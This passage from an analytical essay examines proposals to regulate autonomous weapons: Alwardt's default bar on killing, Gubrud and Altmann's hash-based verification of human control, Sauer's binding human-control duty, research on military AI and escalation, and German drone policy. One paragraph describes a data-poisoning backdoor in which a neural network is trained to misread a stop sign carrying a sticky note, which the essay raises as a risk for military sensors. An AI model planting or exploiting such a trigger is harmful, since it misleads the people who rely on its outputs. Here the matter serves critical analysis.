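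| Human control | none | built into the design and limits on use | a well-informed person must trigger every shell |

Sauer accepts the frigate's system even though it selects and attacks targets by itself in autonomous mode. He would accept the tank's gun only on the condition in the last row. A definition based only on whether a machine selects and attacks targets would put the frigate's system and Alwardt's weapon in the same category.

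Alwardt concedes that his method needs more detailed work and has yet to be shown feasible. The hardest part is probably weighing the factors against each other, since he gives no rule for how much human control can make up for poor sensors or a crowded street. MARA at least had explicit weights, even if they were arbitrary. The scenario method leaves these judgments to negotiators, who may be better placed to make them but also have national interests to defend.

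### A default bar on killing

Alwardt's most specific idea about human control is to program unmanned weapons to protect human life by default. The machine could not analyse targets, select them or kill people on its own. An operator could still use it to kill, but only by taking full control, assessing the situation, setting the aim and firing.

If a supervisor who holds only a veto hesitates, is distracted or loses the radio link, the machine fires, whereas under Alwardt's default it does not fire unless the operator acts. Alwardt holds that the person who attacks bears direct responsibility for the killing, because that person made the decision and cannot claim merely to have failed to stop a computer.

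The proposal has a military drawback that he doesn't discuss. Armed forces want autonomy largely because it removes the delay of remote control and lets weapons work when an enemy jams their communications. A weapon that needs a person to take over loses both advantages whenever it attacks people. The scope of the ban is also unclear. If it covers all independent target selection, it would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode. If it covers only killing, the Phalanx could keep shooting at missiles, but its computer would have to recognize a crewed aircraft.

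Alwardt compared the idea of a prohibition that exists only in software to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, and admitted that it will "remain science fiction for the time being". The programming would have to be permanently secure and open to verification by others, and he knew of no trusted way to achieve either. States keep such software secret and can change it after an inspection. A government that signed the agreement could prepare a second version for wartime.

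### Checking after the attack

For monitoring how states use unmanned weapons, Alwardt cites a proposal by two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to prove that software contains no autonomous option. They would therefore have states show afterwards that a person controlled a particular attack. It would work like this:

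1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns the record into a *hash*, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recording device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
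4. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the code from the control station. The command must precede the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization regularly collect the codes. If they suspect an autonomous attack, they ask the state for the record and check that it still produces the same hash.

The inspectors learn nothing about tactics from the codes and never see the weapon's source code. This would get around Turkey's 2026 reservation about sharing code, though a state would still have to accept the boxes and release some records.

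Altmann's 2024 version adds that states would hand over records months later, when they no longer matter for the fighting, and that inspectors could choose attacks at random as well as follow up suspicions. Suspicious signs would include reactions too fast for a human and more independent groups of drones than a state could plausibly have operators for. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

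A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but the record could have been false from the start. A state could also keep unregistered weapons without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They rely on the scale of development and testing to expose a large secret programme. In 2024 Altmann still called for a systematic study of cheating and for tests of the boxes, first in simulations and later with real hardware.

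A video of an operator's hands also cannot show whether that person thought about the target or just accepted a computer's suggestion. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine assessment. This strict standard would exclude much of the targeting software that militaries now want.

The scheme would suit Alwardt's default bar quite well, because it can show that a person took control before a lethal attack. But a rival worried about a surprise attack would care more about whether the bar is present in the software of a weapon that has not fired yet, which the scheme cannot show.

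Recent research on verifying AI agreements offers only limited help because most of it concerns data centres and computer chips. Data centres are large and comparatively few, while a drone's control program can fit on a small onboard computer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres today, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers inspections of military production facilities. It rates them as highly feasible within two to four years but expects a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy to be large barriers.

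Cryptographers can also prove, without revealing an AI model, that it produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one such proof took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Weapons may use much smaller models, and a check made after an attack does not need to be fast. But the proof would cover only the output being checked, so it would not rule out a second program on the weapon.

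### A duty without verification

Sauer proposes making human control a binding legal duty. He divides an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target, and asks whether a person or a machine performs each function. Because almost any weapon can gain autonomous functions, he sees little point in defining a category of banned hardware. He also sees no need for the distinction between automatic and autonomous systems that Alwardt and Krüger had tried to draw.

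Sauer suggests that states first agree on the principle of human control, then compare case studies of particular weapons, and finally set different requirements for different circumstances. These requirements would include minimum standards for the design of controls and procedures for using the weapon. Alwardt's scenarios could serve as material for the case studies. Sauer expected the Convention to produce no more than a political declaration or a catalogue of good practice. He says little about how anyone would check compliance with a binding duty.

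That may be less of a defect than it seems. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither has any compliance measures. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider such agreements fragile, but their figure does not show how often states cheat on them.

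The temptation to cheat is probably greater for autonomous weapons than it was for blinding lasers. Altmann argues that a state which secretly kept a banned weapon could gain a decisive advantage over an honest rival, and that fear of this would drive even honest states to cheat. Independent inspection is the usual remedy, but it has become rare in new agreements. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. States may also hesitate to request the inspections an agreement allows. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed "challenge inspections" of suspected violations since the 1990s, but as of 2021 no state had used one.

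## Military AI, escalation and German policy, 2018 to 2023

Limits on military AI that are so hard to verify are only worth pursuing if the technology will change war considerably. Alwardt led a project on whether it will at IFSH from October 2019 to January 2021, with Sylvia Kühne, Hendrik Erz and Mirjam Limbrunner. The German Foundation for Peace Research funded it. *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz als Game Changer?* (Alwardt and Kühne 2023), the project's final report, asks whether AI and other software are a "game changer", meaning a surge in technology that revolutionizes parts of warfare. The research ended two years before the report appeared, so the findings predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the rise of AI chatbots.

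The team compared what armed forces hope for with what the technology could deliver. Alwardt directed the work. He and Kühne wrote the conclusions, and Kühne and the other members wrote the detailed analyses. The team had planned a workshop with outside experts, but pandemic restrictions prevented it.

### Expectations and technical limits

Kühne examined 71 primary sources, including strategy papers, and 93 secondary sources on the United States, China, Russia and Israel. All four countries make and export many weapons and had resisted a ban on autonomous ones. She published her first results separately in *The promise of artificial intelligence*. The four governments expected AI to help with almost everything, including commanding troops, understanding the battlefield, warning of attacks, protecting soldiers, moving supplies and combining people with machines. The US Army, for example,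 wanted command to shift from "planning and judgment" to "reaction and autonomy". Such papers are better evidence of what governments want to do than of what they can do. For Russia and China, Kühne also had to rely more on secondary sources.

Kühne also found that the governments rarely meant the same thing by AI as computer scientists do. Of 31 policy documents that defined the term, only four treated AI as a field of research. Most described systems that perceive, predict or decide. She warned that this language tempts people to shift responsibility away from the humans who design and use the systems.

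Erz tested some of the expectations against the technical literature. One American scenario describes an almost fully automatic attack on enemy air defences. A commander starts the process. In Erz's reading, a drone then baits the defenders into firing. Sensors locate the launch site, and software selects the unit best placed to attack, directs the others out of the line of fire and orders new ammunition. Erz considered most of this feasible. The Harpy drone could already fly to a set region on its own, a missile launch stands out in infrared images, and choosing the best-placed unit is an ordinary optimization problem.

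However, a unit that keeps radio silence does not report its position, so the software may overlook it, with deadly results. In the scenario, the system also learns from each attack, which Erz thought unrealistic. Somebody would first have to define success, for instance as a hit with the first shot or the time the units took to get into position.

Recognizing targets in images is another source of error. A classifier sorts images into preset categories by giving each category a probability. If the correct category has only the third-highest probability, a control system that acts on the most probable one will take the wrong action. An object that fits none of the categories still gets a set of probabilities, which may be meaningless.

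Erz also found a bottleneck in communications. Link 16, then the most common data link in NATO, carried at most 1.1 megabits per second, while the highest-quality video can need 240. American drones therefore sent their video over commercial satellites at up to 30 megabits per second, with weaker protection. Insurgents had once intercepted unencrypted drone video using equipment worth about $26.

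Kühne and Limbrunner studied the data used to train AI systems. Militaries collect more data than they can evaluate, but they cannot record enough combat data to train targeting software. Simulations are a poor substitute when nobody knows how the enemy's weapons behave. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Researchers at New York University, for example, trained a self-driving car's neural network to mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. The same method could make a military sensor classify a friend as a foe.

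Alwardt and Kühne conclude that software is already a "force multiplier" that makes existing forces more effective, but not a game changer in the short term. They leave the longer term open and call most predictions about it speculation. Their conclusion is hard to refute because they don't specify how large a change would have to be to count as a game changer, and want states to agree on that themselves. The technical evidence is also narrow, since Erz had to concentrate on military information gathering, where the public information was best.

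Alwardt and Kühne placed all existing AI near the "weak" end of a scale, where people train each system for one task. That may well have been right in 2021, but it is a poor guide to what military AI can do in 2026, when a single general-purpose model can interpret images, write software and carry out long tasks without separate training for each.

### Decisions that nobody can check

Alwardt and Kühne see the greatest risk in how much control people hand over to AI, however weak or strong it is. People can hand over control even if no weapon fires by itself. When a program evaluates huge amounts of data in fractions of a second and a commander has to act on the result immediately, nobody can verify the result in time. The commander still makes the decision, but Alwardt and Kühne doubt that anyone can decide responsibly on this basis.

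The 2026 war on Iran may be an example. Alwardt and Kühne had mentioned Project Maven only in passing, as the best-known case of the Pentagon working with industry, then Google, to evaluate large amounts of data. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds or less. Many teams can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, but it is the kind of pace that Alwardt and Kühne had in mind.

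One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

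If old intelligence was the cause, human planners without AI might have made the same mistake, though a slower process would have given them more time to notice it. A human who makes the final decision is a safeguard only if they can find out that the information is wrong. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab cannot count as confirmation of what Alwardt and Kühne feared.

### From faster weapons to an unstable crisis

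Alwardt and Kühne argue that the same loss of control could make wars more likely or harder to stop. They concede that the project did not study these risks in depth, so this part of their work is an argument for policymakers rather than a research finding.

They first argue that when weapons react much faster than people, faulty information, interference or unexpected behaviour by complex software can cause a misunderstanding that leaves no time to reconsider. A false alarm that an officer might once have questioned for ten minutes could then lead directly to a counterattack.

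In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, Sauer writes that the automated systems of two opponents could react to each other in unforeseen ways, as trading programs have done in financial markets, where they caused sudden "flash crashes". He considers a "flash war" a real risk if humans no longer slow events down.

Suppose two navies program their drones to treat a radar lock as an attack and to return fire within a second. During a patrol, one navy's drone makes a routine radar lock on a drone from the other navy. The second drone fires, and the first navy's other drones detect a real attack and fire back. Every program has worked as designed, and both governments learn of the battle after it has begun. Neither navy could have found the problem in testing, because neither has the other's software.

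The comparison with markets is imperfect. Exchanges can suspend trading and cancel some trades, so a crash is easier to repair than a battle. But trading programs also share a single market and can interact far more often than ships or drones do. Sauer cites no past flash war. Speed is not dangerous everywhere, and he accepts automatic missile defence on frigates. A gun that only shoots at incoming missiles responds to an attack already under way, whereas the drones in the example can start one.

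Alwardt and Kühne also expect governments to use force more readily when they can do so without risking their own soldiers. States may also feel compelled to automate because their rivals do, which would lead to an arms race and speed up every crisis. Kühne's documents lend this some support, since the four governments treated military AI as inevitable and used this to justify their own investment. However, the documents do not show what the governments actually bought.

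The weapons could also spread to many more countries. Grünwald and Kehl (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a technology assessment for the German parliament, note that only the United States had advanced combat drones at the start of the 2000s. By 2020 at least 30 states had them and ten had used them in combat. People steered those drones by remote control, but adding autonomy is largely a matter of software. Erz (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Daten*, points out that software needs no rare raw materials, anyone can copy it as often as they like, and scientists around the world know its underlying algorithms. Discussing the consequences for Germany in 2020, Alwardt warned that no country would keep the advantages of such weapons to itself for long.

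AI might also make crises safer by detecting attacks earlier and giving leaders more time, as the governments in Kühne's study hoped. Erz agreed that software can locate an approaching object, but said it cannot assess how dangerous the object is unless people first define danger in measurable terms. Early warning could therefore help in some crises but produce convincing false alarms in others.

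### Precision and protection

Supporters of autonomous weapons make military and humanitarian arguments. Grünwald and Kehl consider speed and independence from a radio link the decisive military advantages. Some supporters also expect more precise attacks that spare civilians. The United States has argued that less human involvement can be desirable where autonomous functions are faster and more accurate than a person. Others point out that machines feel no anger or desire for revenge, so using them could reduce war crimes.

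The project's material supports part of this case. American forces in Afghanistan used cameras that record many wavelengths of light to find homemade bombs, so soldiers did not have to find them on foot. Israel's Border Protector, a partly automated vehicle with cameras and sensors, patrols areas where snipers and anti-tank missiles threaten crews. These are clear benefits, but neither example requires a machine to decide whom to kill.

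The Pentagon predicted in 2018 that AI would reduce civilian deaths by improving perception and accuracy, but Erz found this claim too vague to assess. An accurate weapon can still select the wrong target. Kühne and Limbrunner doubted that facial recognition could reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, given blurred images, poor light and unbalanced training data. Better software may reduce such errors, but it would not resolve the objection that killing by machine is wrong in principle, or the worry that governments will go to war more easily if their own troops are safe.

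### Setting limits in advance

Alwardt and Kühne want states to agree on visible limits now, because states may otherwise notice a loss of control only after it has happened. They think diplomats have not yet made full use of the argument that military AI threatens security, and they criticize the leading military powers for focusing mainly on their own immediate advantage. Their recommendations are general. They call for more research, intensive international dialogue and early negotiations, and they admit that nobody has solved the problem of verifying software.

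Erz was slightly more hopeful and gave two examples of checks that had worked or looked promising. In 2019 Thorsten Schröder and Ulf Buermeyer used computer forensics to show that the German spyware FinSpy had reached Turkey after export restrictions came into force. A project at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses machine learning to search data streams for signs of weapons proliferation. Both methods look for traces left by a program or a buyer, so they would be less useful against software that a state keeps inside its own weapons and never sends abroad.

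Alwardt's position on definitions also contains a tension. He and Kühne worry that nobody can give generally valid definitions of AI, autonomy or human control, and they hold that states cannot draw limits without them. In his 2021 chapter, he had called the search for such definitions apparently hopeless and proposed using scenarios to get around it, but the final report doesn't take up that proposal.

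Grünwald and Kehl considered a strict definition of autonomous weapons unnecessary for their analysis. They loosely described an autonomous weapon as one that carries out its task with little or no outside control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment. They wrote in 2020 that no such weapon existed yet. Sauer claimed that serious participants had long stopped arguing about definitions and had agreed to discuss the division of work between people and machines instead.

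### Germany's red line and its drones

At the Geneva talks in 2015, Germany described leaving life-and-death decisions to machines alone as a red line. This did not settle what it should do about human-steered drones that might gain more autonomy with each software update.

Weber, Rinke and Alwardt (2018) introduced a journal issue on civilian and military drones with *Dr. Strangelove, or how I learned to stop worrying*. They wrote that all most drones could do on their own at the time was steady themselves and fly to a destination. They expected this to change, and called for a public debate as extensive as the one about self-driving cars. In the same issue, Bernhard Koch and Rinke argued that armed drones are morally questionable because they protect one side's soldiers while putting people on the other side in greater danger.

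The German armed forces had flown unarmed reconnaissance drones for years, over Afghanistan and later Mali. On 11 May 2020 the Defence Ministry invited military experts, international lawyers and church representatives to discuss whether to arm them. Alwardt commented the same day in an IFSH press release, *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020). The release contains no mention of him attending the hearing.

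Alwardt did not reject armed drones outright. He argued that before voting for them, Germany should set out when and under what conditions it may use them, who is responsible, and how parliament can exercise full control. He also wanted Germany to respond to the effects on international security with arms control initiatives or confidence-building measures, and to clarify in advance how to prevent a gradual move from armed drones to fully autonomous weapons and what the limits are.

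Germany could meet the first of these conditions with its own laws and orders. The last is much harder because Germany could bind itself but could not verify that other countries were doing the same. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliamentary committees approved weapons for the drones that Germany leases from Israel.

Grünwald and Kehl wrote the assessment for parliament, which appeared in October 2020, five months after the hearing. Their office also commissioned outside expert opinions on the subject, including one on ethics by Koch and Rinke.

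Around 2022, Sauer found that Germany still had no binding, up-to-date strategy for autonomy in weapons. The last three coalition agreements had contained short passages against weapons outside human control, and German diplomats had worked closely with France at the UN to seek prohibitions and obligations. But the armed forces had no general rule, even though they already used autonomous functions in Patriot air defence batteries and on frigates.

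Alwardt and Kühne put their hopes in international negotiations. Sauer thought waiting for them was pointless and wanted Germany to regulate its own weapons first, so that it could argue credibly for an agreement. Under his proposal, Germany would keep all its weapons under effective human control and give up any that could not be kept under such control, as well as those designed to target only people, for instance by their faces, gait or body heat. Commanders would turn these principles into specific procedures for each kind of operation.

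Sauer expects no military disadvantage from this rule, since he assumes that the German armed forces would not use autonomous weapons against people anyway. His argument depends largely on that assumption. If an opponent used such weapons successfully on a large scale, German commanders might want them too, and the rule would then be a military disadvantage.
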